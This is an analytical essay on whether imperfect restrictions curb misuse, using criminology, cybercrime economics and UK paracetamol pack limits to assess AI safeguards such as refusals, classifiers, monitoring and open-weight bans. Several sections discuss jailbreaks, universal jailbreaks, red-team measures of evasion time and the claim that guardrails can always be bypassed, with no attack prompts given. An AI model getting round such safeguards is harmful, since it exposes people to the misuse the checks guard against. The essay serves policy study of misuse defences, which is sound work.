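# Do imperfect technical restrictions reduce misuse? Evidence from weapons and other dual-use technologies, applied to AI models

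## What an imperfect restriction is and how its effect is measured

A dual-use technology can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes. The term once referred mainly to goods with both civilian and military applications. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) describes how it widened to include crimes unrelated to war as language tools became available to everyone. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) applies the term in this wider sense to AI models, and notes that nuclear and life-science researchers faced the same dilemma long before.

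*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Replacing "AI" with "a product" makes the definition apply equally well to other dual-use products such as painkillers, firearms and fertiliser. The paper acknowledges that people disagree about what counts as harmful, and keeps to cases that most would recognise.

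Manufacturers, AI developers and governments often respond to misuse by placing a technical limit on the product itself. Such a limit is an imperfect restriction if some users can notice, evade or defeat it, as is true of nearly all real limits. Its effect on would-be misusers, the people or groups that would try the harmful use if nothing hindered them, matters most in judging it. A restriction adds friction to their task, meaning extra time, skill, money or risk.

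Restrictions can be imperfect in several ways. A partial restriction covers only some products or uses. For example, a limit on one painkiller leaves others available. A detectable restriction is one that users can tell is there. Anderljung and Hazell note that speed cameras lose much of their effect on drivers who know where the cameras are. Detectability can also help, since people who know that a restriction exists but not how far it extends may avoid more than it covers. A circumventable restriction is one that users can easily defeat, such as the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which users could switch off with trivial effort.

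These defects need not occur together. For example, anyone can see a good lock, but few people can open it. Partial coverage can lead to substitution (switching to another product or method), while circumventability can lead to workarounds (defeating the restriction while still using the restricted product).

### Limits on AI models

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* uses "misuse safeguards" to mean the technical measures developers take to stop users from getting harmful information or actions from an AI system.

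The most familiar safeguard is training a model to refuse certain requests. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* explains that developers do this by further training an existing model on example answers, or on ratings of its answers by people or other AI systems. Developers can also keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training data, but only before training begins.

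A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which one classifier screens each request and another checks the request and the answer together. Account monitoring covers many requests from the same user, and the developer can warn, suspend or ban a user whose requests the classifiers keep blocking.

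None of this identifies the user. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, observes that the same question may be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. He proposes vetted access, in which the developer gives a restricted capability only to users whose identity or purpose it has checked. The bluntest restriction is to withhold the model altogether. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, think this is right for systems built to cause harm and may be wise for dual-use systems if their dangers become severe enough.

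Most of these limits depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes it as files that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter. The developer then has no accounts to monitor, and users can remove any classifier.

### Preventing misuse and hampering use

All six limits act early in what Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse Chain, in which somebody acquires the capability, the misuse does its harm, and then others respond. If the misuse is making sexual images of a real person without consent, a developer can stop its image generator from producing them (capability), a social media platform can find and remove them (harm), and a court can punish whoever made them (response).

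Limits at the capability stage tend to be imprecise because the developer knows little at that point. A question about breaking into a computer network may come from a criminal or from someone hired to secure it. Later stages provide more evidence, such as what the user did with the answer. This is partly why societies mostly catch and punish offenders instead of removing the means of offending. They make exceptions where waiting for an offence is intolerable, as with nuclear weapons and the precursors of chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell would make an exception for AI where the potential harm is large, later measures are insufficient, and developers can target the limit narrowly. They accept that such a limit may be imperfect. For AI systems that predict toxic molecules, they acknowledge that some determined people could train their own, but still think it worth reducing the number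 who can cause harm.

But nearly every measure that prevents misuse also hampers legitimate use, a problem they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They ask decision-makers to compare the harm from misuse with the good from legitimate use, and to compare how heavily the restriction falls on each. The second comparison depends largely on false positives, the legitimate requests or uses that a restriction blocks.

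Suppose that a hypothetical model receives one harmful request for every million legitimate ones, and that a classifier blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. The classifier then blocks about 11,000 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops. Whether that is justified depends on the severity of the harm: it would be well worth it to prevent a nerve agent, but not a rude poem.

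### Counting the harm prevented

A blocked request is not yet a prevented harm, because the person who made it will do something next. Suppose that, of all would-be misusers, a share *a* gives up. A share *b* switches to a substitute that is *k* times as harmful. The rest get round the restriction and do as much harm as before. If total harm was 1 at the start, it is now (1 − *a* − *b*) + *bk*, so it has fallen by

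*a* + *b*(1 − *k*).

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.3. If the substitute is exactly as harmful as the original (*k* = 1), harm falls by 30%, all because of the people who gave up. If the substitute is half as harmful (*k* = 0.5), harm falls by 45%. If it is twice as harmful (*k* = 2), the people who switched add as much harm as the people who gave up remove, so total harm doesn't change. Above *k* = 2, the restriction increases harm. These numbers are illustrative, and any losses to legitimate users must still be subtracted from the benefit the formula gives.

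Criminologists have long made the same distinction in studying displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* calls displacement benign when the new crime does less harm than the original, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and malign when it does more. In its worked example, crime falls by 100 in the area that police target and rises by 50 in a comparison area because of displacement. The net reduction is 50, so the policing still helped even though displacement offset half of its effect.

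The formula makes two simplifications. It treats everyone who gets around the restriction as unaffected by it, although the restriction may have delayed them or exposed them to the police. It also treats would-be misusers as interchangeable. Suppose a restriction stops 30 clumsy people out of 100 but lets through the only one capable of mass murder. Then *a* is 0.3 if it measures the share of people stopped, but close to zero if it measures the share of expected harm prevented, which is what matters for catastrophic misuse.

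### What a workaround shows

Demonstrating a workaround shows that the remaining share in the formula, 1 − *a* − *b*, need not be zero, but it does not establish how large that share is. This matters for AI models because a workaround nearly always exists. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found some form of bypass for every system it tested, but also found that safeguards were getting better. Anyone who treats one jailbreak (a workaround that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards should block) as proof of failure cannot detect that improvement.

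Clymer and colleagues offer a more useful measure, which compares the time a workaround takes with the time a misuser is willing to spend. They imagine a developer who pays a red team of testers to get a representative set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and who records how many requests each tester fulfils and how many hours this takes. Experts then estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with the time spent, and how much time novices are willing to spend. If a novice with an unprotected model makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the same requests, and hence the same chance of success, take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading the safeguards.

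Suppose a novice needs 20 days with an unprotected model to reach a certain chance of success, and evading a restriction adds 30 days. A novice who gives up after 40 days now has a lower chance, even though the workaround works every time. If the novice could reach the same chance in 40 days without AI, the workaround is not worth using, because it takes 30 days and saves only 20. The restriction has then eliminated the model's uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could do without it.

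This reasoning is much weaker against a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour. Once someone publishes one, others don't have to spend time finding it, so *E*(*r*) drops sharply for everyone at once. The developer must then rely on responding quickly. In a simulation with example settings, Clymer and colleagues found that risk took three months to cross the danger threshold after such a jailbreak appeared, because the novices in their model need a long time to make use of it. A developer that repaired the safeguards or restricted access within a month would keep risk below that threshold.

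They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and admit that some of its assumptions are false. It covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and they say that such an argument is hard to sustain where a handful of requests is enough to cause great harm. So a demonstrated workaround can be strong evidence against a restriction, depending on how long it took to find, how easily other people can reuse it and how long it keeps working.

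### Reading a fall in misuse

The opposite error is to conclude that a restriction worked because one kind of misuse declined. Misusers may have switched to something else, which is a concern with the reformulation of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. An evaluation therefore has to count all harm of the relevant sort, not just harm done with the restricted product. Misuse may also have been going to decline anyway. Basu, Meghani and Siddiqi (2017), in *Evaluating the Health Impact of Large-Scale Public Policy Changes*, note that cigarette sales in California were already falling before Proposition 99 introduced tobacco controls in 1988. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole drop to the law.

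An interrupted time series deals with this by projecting the earlier trend forward. Researchers take regular measurements from before and after a known date, work out where the old trend would have led, and compare that with what happened. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, who list changes to paracetamol packaging among the method's uses, write the standard model as

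*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*X* + β₃*TX*.

Here *Y* is the outcome, *T* is time, and *X* is 0 before the change and 1 after it. β₁ is the trend before the change, β₂ is any sudden jump or drop when it happens, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. The paper's worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places in January 2005. Hospital data covering 59 months, with 600 to 1,100 admissions for acute coronary events each month, give an estimated 11% drop in admissions at the ban.

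The method's main weakness is that another event at about the same time may have caused the change. For example, Italian hospitals had been introducing a new diagnostic test for heart damage since 2000, which could have changed how many cases doctors recorded. Researchers can also mislead themselves if they look at the data before choosing the shape of effect that fits best, so Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend choosing the shape beforehand.

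Comparing places guards against such a coincidence, provided that it affected both places equally. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If smoking in California goes from A₁ to A₂ while smoking in Colorado, which passed no similar law, goes from B₁ to B₂, the estimated effect is (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁). Where a restriction applies everywhere, researchers can compare places where the product was common with places where it was rare, since the restriction should have a larger effect where the product was common. The estimate assumes that both places would have changed by the same amount without the restriction. Researchers can check whether their trends were parallel beforehand but, as Basu and colleagues stress, not whether later events affected both places equally. Neither method helps much when misuse is so rare that most months have no recorded cases.

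Substitution can also bias the comparison. Suppose that two towns each record 100 misuses a year. One restricts the product, and 30 of its misuses move to the other town, but none are prevented. The first town now records 70 and the second 130, so the formula gives a fall of 60 when the true effect across both towns is zero. If the restriction instead makes people in the second town more cautious too, the formula understates the benefit. Basu and colleagues describe how some researchers have partly checked for such effects by testing whether the supposedly unaffected group also changed abruptly on the day the policy began.

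## Three views of imperfect restrictions

People can agree on how to measure a restriction's effect and still expect very different results. Some think that even a weak restriction prevents a good deal of harm, because most would-be misusers give up easily (the friction view). Others think it prevents little and mostly hinders legitimate users (the sceptical view). Still others think that a restriction with gaps may be good enough against fraud or harassment, but not where a single success could kill many people (the strict view). Hardly anyone holds any of these views in pure form, and the writers who come closest concede a good deal to the other two.

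### The friction view

The best-developed version comes from criminology. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, argues that criminologists have confused explaining crime with explaining criminals. A crime needs an opportunity as well as a motivated offender, and opportunities may be easier to change than people. He traces the idea to British government research in the 1960s and 1970s on young offenders in hostels and training schools. Whether a youth ran away or reoffended while living there seemed to depend more on how staff managed the institution than on his personality or background.

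Situational crime prevention, the approach that grew out of this work, changes the immediate setting so that a specific kind of crime becomes harder, riskier, less rewarding or more difficult to excuse. The College of Policing's *Focusing on specific settings to prevent crime* sorts 25 techniques under these four aims and a fifth, reducing provocations. An AI model's refusal mainly makes misuse harder, while account monitoring makes it riskier. A refusal may also remove an excuse, since someone who keeps rewording a refused request can hardly claim not to know that the developer forbids it.

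In Clarke's view, this works on more than casual offenders, because even enraged or determined offenders take some account of risk and difficulty. He points to baggage screening, which virtually eliminated aircraft hijackings, and to physical security that substantially reduced robberies of post offices and banks. Obscene phone calls also seem to have become much rarer in New Jersey once people could see who was calling, although preventing them had looked hopeless because the motive was sexual and the victims were apparently random.

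The book deliberately collects successes, with only some discussion of failures, so it shows that such measures can work but not how often they do. Baggage screening is also an awkward example for the friction view, because airports screen nearly every passenger, which is closer to complete control than to a small obstacle.

Clarke reports that research on whether blocked offenders turn to other targets or crimes "has generally found rather little displacement". Part of his explanation is moral. Many people would steal small items from their employer, but few of them would mug someone if those items were locked away. Offences also differ in the skills and equipment they need. In one British city, burglars looking for cash or jewellery went on foot to older houses near the centre, while burglars looking for televisions drove to newer suburbs, where they needed somewhere discreet to park. A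 measure that stops one group may not affect the other, so Clarke insists on tailoring measures to highly specific crimes. By the same reasoning, "AI misuse" is much too broad a category, because a refusal that deters teenagers from making fake nudes of their classmates is poor evidence about whether refusals deter ransomware gangs.

Miessler (2026), in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, applies the idea to people acting on impulse. He notes that handguns and fentanyl are available all over the world, yet grocery stores don't stock them in the convenience aisle, because we want an obstacle between a bad impulse and the act. Similarly, he wants a popular AI model to decline when someone asks for help with suicide or murder, and to ask what is going on. He grants that other models will help with those things, but thinks they shouldn't be the norm for billions of people.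 He also doesn't want to keep powerful AI in a few hands, and supports open models at least as good as any closed one. His essay offers an analogy but no data, and the analogy holds only if people who meet an obstacle cool off instead of coming back the next day with a different tool.

#### Misusers who want money

Most internet users appear to come to no harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) begins from this fact, which is hard to reconcile with the common assumption in computer security that a defender must block every possible attack because an intruder will look for the weakest point. Their explanation is that a criminal who attacks people en masse must make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let a thief into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information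 is worth.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the condition as

*E*{*G*} − *C* > 0,

where *E*{*G*} is the average gain per attack, counting the failures, and *C* is the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. Both of those are harder than they look. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and that the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker must then find some visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, after decades of research. Stolen bank passwords are also less valuable than they seem, because banks reverse most fraudulent transfers. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third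 of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million.

On this account, a restriction only has to make misuse unprofitable, even if people can still break it. If a hypothetical scam earns an average of $1.00 per attempt and costs 80 cents, a restriction that adds 30 cents to the cost would end it. The same 30 cents wouldn't stop a scam that earns $50 per attempt. So the benefit depends on how many misusers are close to breaking even, which can't be determined by examining the restriction.

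The effect of an imperfect restriction also depends on whether each misuser has to do the work of getting around it. Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked, so that *C*(2*N*) is much smaller than 2*C*(*N*). Spam is scalable, unlike breaking into homes to read screens. He is interested in defences that make scalable attacks unscalable, such as a tiny charge for every email. By the same logic, a published universal jailbreak turns misuse of an AI model into a scalable attack.

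Herley says his analysis covers only attackers who want money. If the possible gain is infinite or attacks cost nothing, his condition doesn't constrain attackers, and the defender can't safely neglect any defence. No real gain is infinite, but people who want to kill as many others as possible don't need their attacks to recover what they cost.

#### Guardrails that are always incomplete

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reaches the friction view through an argument that looks like a proof of the opposite. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts the incompleteness theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic and can be generated by a finite set of rules leaves some truths unproved. Adding one of those truths as a new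 axiom still leaves others unproved. Vassilev likewise treats an AI system's guardrails as a finite set of rules, and concludes that some prompt will always get past them. The paper's 2025 preprint defines guardrails broadly, to include cleaning training data, training a model to refuse, safety classifiers, and programs that run alongside the model to enforce a policy.

Vassilev can believe the theorem and still want guardrails, because a proof that a successful prompt exists doesn't establish how long it would take to find one. According to NIST, he proposes that testers search constantly for new jailbreaks, that developers update the guardrails in response, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to reach the point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

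The theorem doesn't show that developers can reach that state, and Vassilev gives a reason to doubt that they can. Finding and using unknown flaws in conventional software has often taken the resources of a nation state, but AI models accept ordinary language, which offers practically limitless ways to disguise a harmful request. Only testing can show whether defenders can keep attacks difficult enough.

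Adding layers is one way to make misuse harder. If three layers each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, an attempt gets through all three one time in a thousand (0.1³). Of a thousand fraud attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, about one still would, which people who value restrictions for the friction they add would consider an excellent result.

Several findings would count against the friction view. The most direct would be that total harm continues on its old trend after a small obstacle appears. Another would be that the people who give up are mostly dabblers who would have failed anyway, since a restriction could then block many attempts while preventing very few harms. A third would be that one skilled person's workaround usually reaches everyone else within days. The existence of workarounds alone would not count against the view, because its holders already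 assume there will be some.

### The sceptical view

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise an objection that doesn't depend on jailbreaks. Phishing emails trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment, but the email itself might just remind someone of a deadline and ask them to click a link. The malicious part is the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, which would be absurd.

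A misuser can leave out whatever facts make a request harmful, so the developer must choose between helping the misuser and refusing everyone who asks for something similar. Most defence against misuse therefore has to happen where misusers use the model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious websites catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Disinformation is a second example. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Even a model that never wrote a falsehood could therefore help a propagandist, who would ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately. Those requests would not trigger the restriction, so the propagandist would not need to work around it.

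This also complicates Herley's reassuring calculation, in which he counts tailored phishing as unscalable because somebody has to research each victim. Narayanan and Kapoor found in their own small tests that language models could use public information to write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person. If so, AI lowers one of the barriers that protected most internet users, and a model can't easily recognise the requests involved as harmful.

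#### How much context a restriction needs

They allow some exceptions. Child sexual abuse images are harmful whatever the user intends, so a model should refuse to make them. They originally listed sexual images made without consent as another exception, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person depicted has consented. They still think it is worthwhile for many developers to block all nude images, because this inconveniences legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would.

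The correction is important, even though it appears in a footnote. It means that a restriction applied without context can still be useful, but it also blocks legitimate uses, and whether it is worth having depends on what those are. Biology is a harder case than nudes or emails. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to be sure of not assisting bioterrorists. Someone who holds the friction view can accept that and reply that nobody needs to be sure. Blocking the more revealing requests would still force a misuser to break the project into innocent-looking pieces, which takes knowledge that a novice may not have.

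They also doubted that AI added much, since information about creating pathogens was already on the internet and the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the pathogen. The comparison with the internet has weakened now that some advanced models without safeguards against bioweapons exceed expert-level performance on numerous virology tests, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports. Although these tests don't establish how much the models would help in a laboratory, the results are hard to dismiss as better web search.

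Narayanan and Kapoor did see some value in restrictions that use more context. An analyst who reviews hundreds of requests from one account has much more information than a model answering a single request, and the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter people. They thought monitoring was technically much easier than building safety into the model, but complained that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well it worked.

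#### Who bears the burden

Objections on behalf of legitimate users are older than AI. Clarke describes critics on the American right who say that situational prevention punishes the law-abiding by infringing their freedom and privacy, while doing nothing about offenders' guilt. He says liberal critics object that it treats symptoms and diverts attention from the causes of crime. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar charge about AI. They argue that safety is not a property of models, though it would be convenient for everyone if it were, because companies could then certify a model as safe and researchers could keep using familiar methods. On this account, a restriction does harm if it persuades people that they needn't build defences that would have worked.

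But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that those other defences also place a great burden on the rest of society. Now that anyone can generate a realistic video, for instance, everybody has to relearn how to judge whether a video is authentic. A fair comparison would weigh that burden against the harm from false positives, since a developer that doesn't restrict its model passes work on to other people.

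#### Restrictions that expire

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner is sceptical for a different reason. She thinks misusers will eventually be able to switch. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she accepts most of the case for strict control. She agrees that AI is advancing in fields like coding and scientific research, that this could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably prevent an attack that might kill thousands or millions. She rejects only the conclusion that the answer is to stop dangerous models from spreading.

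Her argument depends on the difference between a frontier target and a fixed-capability target. The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, so a government that wants to track whoever is in the lead can watch a few enormous projects. But the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls rapidly once somebody has reached it. Toner says that often only a couple of years separate a capability that needs a world-class computing cluster from one that runs on a gaming chip in a laptop. Helping a novice to engineer smallpox is a fixed capability, so it gets cheaper to reach over time and stays just as dangerous when better models appear.

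She compares this with an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. As it shrank, control would become more invasive and less effective. At first, inspectors could watch the large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

Toner would instead have society prepare for a capability between its first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. She calls this period, when society knows what is coming, an adaptation buffer. Infrastructure operators could rework their security. Governments could tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in broad-spectrum antivirals. She says she is no expert in these fields and offers the measures as a sketch.

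This argument for resilience still leaves a role for imperfect restrictions. Toner favours limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, and values the usual lag of months or years before open equivalents of new models appear. Toner, a leading sceptic, therefore largely accepts the friction view's reply to the sceptics, that restrictions provide the time needed to build resilience.

The value of the extra time depends on how people use it. Suppose a dangerous capability will be widely available in 12 months and the defences take 18 months to build. If work starts now, society is exposed for six months, and a restriction that delays the spread by another six months removes that exposure. If work starts only once the capability has spread, society is exposed for 18 months with or without the restriction, which only postpones the exposure. Toner acknowledges that even a well-used buffer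 may be too short, for example if somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

The sceptics would have to revise their view if restrictions repeatedly produced large falls in total harm with no matching rise elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be much weaker if most real misusers stated their purpose plainly, or if classifiers could infer that purpose from a pattern of requests without blocking many legitimate users. Toner's argument would be weaker if dangerous capabilities stayed expensive for a decade, so that restricting a few developers kept working.

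### The strict view

Most of the harms discussed so far are common enough that a restriction can be judged by the average share it prevents. A restriction that prevents 60% of frauds does a great deal of good, even though the other 40% still harm people. Preventing the same share is less reassuring when each remaining success could kill a large part of the population.

Return to the three layers that let through one attempt in a thousand. With *n* independent layers that each fail with probability *p*, and *N* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

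1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)^*N*.

With *p* = 0.1, *n* = 3 and *N* = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The same safeguards that prevent 99.9% of frauds would probably fail to prevent a catastrophe if people made a thousand serious attempts and one success were enough. Two more layers of the same quality would reduce the chance to about 1%. Both figures assume that layers fail independently, which they rarely do. A phrasing that hides a request's meaning from one classifier may also hide it from the next, and if all the layers fail together, five are no better than one. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how many people would seriously attempt to cause a catastrophe.

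Hendrycks and colleagues give reasons to think that some AI misuse belongs in this category. They argue that AI could give small groups abilities that once required a state. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that, despite its limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 by releasing the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A similar group with expert guidance might do far worse, particularly with a pathogen, because a small release can spread on its own and become a worldwide disaster.

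They then argue that attackers have the advantage. A pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a vaccine or treatment. Power grids and water systems often run software with known flaws for years, sometimes because the operators can't interrupt service or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. An attacker needs only one flaw, so defenders must find them all. They conclude that dual-use technologies should be spread widely if they favour defence, but restricted if they favour offence and could cause a catastrophe.

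They acknowledge that the premise about offence doesn't hold everywhere. Frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be much more resilient. Their case for strictness therefore applies to pathogens and neglected infrastructure, and someone could accept it there while favouring light restrictions on most other uses of AI.

#### How much robustness they ask for

Despite these premises, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy that "layers multiple defenses rather than demand airtight safety guarantees", which they think may be unattainable. They want to control the advanced chips that AI runs on, protect the files that make up the most capable models, and stop misusers from getting dangerous help from models that the public can use, and they accept imperfect defenses at each point.

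For chips, they propose location checks and tamper-resistant features to reduce the expected number that smugglers can use. For the model files, they want security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists but not the most capable states, because the higher standard would slow developers and drive away foreign researchers. For public models, they call current safeguards "fairly robust" when developers combine them, and say that some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempted jailbreaks before one succeeded. They would give virologists vetted access and remove users who try to bypass the safeguards. In the formula, bans lower *N* and layered safeguards lower *pⁿ*.

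They also describe low, medium and high degrees of control in seven policy areas, and recommend the medium degree in each. They classify a model that refuses anything that might be harmful or offensive as high control, and label it "sanctimonious AI".

The only outright prohibition they want is an international agreement that nobody may publish the weights (the files that make up an open-weight model) of a model with the abilities of an expert virologist. A developer can repair a safeguard after somebody defeats it, but publication is irreversible because the developer can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. For everything else, they rely on many imperfect restrictions that together keep the overall risk low. This makes their view closer to Vassilev's than their talk of weapons of mass destruction suggests.

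Their view is also closer to Toner's than she acknowledges. She says they are very explicit about wanting to prevent the spread of misusable models indefinitely. But they write that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives policymakers time to increase resilience, for example by strengthening infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment. They expect policymakers to be more willing to pay for this once AI is more prominent and has made economies richer.

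The remaining disagreement is mostly about open-weight models and chips. Toner would delay the release of dangerous models, while Hendrycks and colleagues would ban it with no stated end date. A ban on publishing one developer's model doesn't prevent another from training an equally dangerous one later for much less money. Hendrycks and colleagues would control chips to prevent this, but Toner thinks that works only against projects that need enormous numbers of them. She calls export controls useless for preventing somebody from stacking eight chips in a basement. Her argument seems stronger for a fixed level of capability, unless costs stop falling. But a ban that lasts only a few years could still be worthwhile if defences against engineered pathogens take that long to build.

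Historical evidence would undermine the strict view if partial obstacles had repeatedly stopped determined groups, for example because each delay exhausted their money or exposed them to the police. Near-complete control would then be unnecessary. The evidence would also undermine the view if getting the restricted item was a small part of the work, so that a single breach rarely led to a usable weapon. It would support the strict view if groups had succeeded through the one gap that governments left open. The absence of catastrophes is weak evidence either way, because it could reflect good controls or a lack of serious attempts.

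### Questions that divide the views

These positions differ mainly in their answers to six questions, and other technologies have a longer record than AI on some of those questions.

- How far do small obstacles reduce completed harm, and not just attempts?
- Do those who meet an obstacle switch to something else, and how harmful is the substitute?
- How fast do workarounds spread from the people who find them to everyone else?
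- Do partial controls delay determined groups, and is the delay long enough for the police to find them or for defences to improve?
- What do legitimate users lose? Refusing all nude images and refusing all virology would both be blunt, but the second could hold up the research that produces vaccines.
- How much protection do rare catastrophes demand? Evidence can't settle this one alone. Two people may agree that a set of safeguards cuts the chance of a disaster from 10% to 1%, and still disagree about whether anyone should release a model that carries the remaining 1%.

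## Small obstacles: medicine packs, firearms and car locks

If the friction view is right, a restriction should prevent some harm even when a determined person can easily get round it. Medicine packs, guns and cars offer good evidence on this, because governments and insurers have counted deaths and thefts for decades. Some restrictions are rules about sales rather than product features, but they also work by adding friction.

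### Smaller packs of paracetamol

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is a common painkiller that can fatally damage the liver in overdose. In September 1998 the UK government limited how many tablets of paracetamol or aspirin shops could sell in one pack. *UK legislation on analgesic packs* (Hawton, Simkin and colleagues, 2004) acknowledges that buyers could get around the limit by visiting several shops, but notes that people who overdose often act on impulse and take what is already in the house. The law was mainly meant to keep those household stocks small.

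In *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013) used an interrupted time series to test whether the law limiting pack sizes reduced deaths. For each quarter from 1993 to 2009, they counted the people in England and Wales who died after an overdose of paracetamol alone, with or without alcohol, where the coroner recorded suicide or undetermined intent. They then extended the trend from the 23 quarters before the law across the 45 quarters after it. On average, 17 fewer people died per quarter than projected, a fall of about 43%, or 765 fewer deaths over the 45 quarters. The 95% confidence interval is 9 to 25 fewer deaths per quarter, or about 400 to 1,100 in total.

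The estimated fall depends heavily on the projection, which assumes that the earlier trend would have continued for another 11 years. Assuming instead that deaths would have levelled off gives a fall of 35%.

Their evidence on liver damage is weaker. Registrations for paracetamol-related liver transplants fell by 61%, but this result was no longer statistically significant under the more cautious assumption, and the number of actual transplants did not fall significantly. The abstract of *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) incorrectly gives the 61% as a fall in transplants, although the results section correctly gives it as a fall in registrations.

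The law doesn't seem to have reduced the number of attempts. Gunnell and colleagues found that an Oxford hospital saw about 567 non-fatal paracetamol overdoses a year from 1993 to 1998, and about 602 a year from 1999 to 2009. But the overdoses became less severe, a benefit that counting only attempts would have missed. Hawton and colleagues (2004) found that large paracetamol overdoses fell by 20% in the second and third years after the law.

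Legitimate users lost very little. Total sales of paracetamol rose from 520 million tablets in 1996–7 to 580 million in 2001–2, because people bought more packs.

#### People who switched and people who got round the limit

Some people switched to ibuprofen, which the law didn't cover. Ibuprofen overdoses rose by 27% in the second and third years, but Hawton and colleagues found little or no effect on deaths. Eleven people died after overdoses involving ibuprofen in the five years before the law and 13 in the three years after it, and all of them had also taken other drugs. In the formula for total harm, *b* was above zero because some people switched, but *k* was small because the substitute was much less harmful. Greater use of drugs like ibuprofen could also have caused more stomach bleeding. Gunnell and colleagues found no rise in hospital admissions for it, although growing use of anti-ulcer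 medicines may have hidden some milder harm.

They also interviewed 60 patients in Oxford who had survived larger overdoses. Half had acted within an hour of first thinking of overdosing, which fits the reasoning behind the law. But nine had known about the limit and got round it, and 52 of the 58 who answered the question said they would still have taken an overdose if packs had been smaller.

The interviewers spoke only to people whom the limit had failed to protect, so the answers were likely to look bad for the friction view. Anyone who took a small overdose because there were few tablets in the house was not eligible. Interviewing only people who had jailbroken an AI model would give a similarly bleak picture of its safeguards.

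A tighter limit doesn't clearly work better. In 2001, Ireland set a smaller maximum pack size and allowed only one pack per sale. Gunnell and colleagues found that people who reached hospital there had taken about as much as those in England, but from more packs.

#### Did the law cause the fall?

*Interrupted time-series analysis of regulations to reduce paracetamol (acetaminophen) poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007) questions whether the law on pack sizes reduced paracetamol deaths. It compares the death rate from paracetamol with the rates for other drugs and for suicides that didn't involve drugs. If the law had a specific effect, the ratio of the paracetamol death rate to each of the others should have changed when the law came in. Paracetamol deaths fell from 8.8 per million people in 1997 to about 5.3 per million in 2004, but deaths from aspirin and antidepressants fell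 in a similar way, and suicides without drugs declined at a similar rate. The law may have coincided with a general decline.

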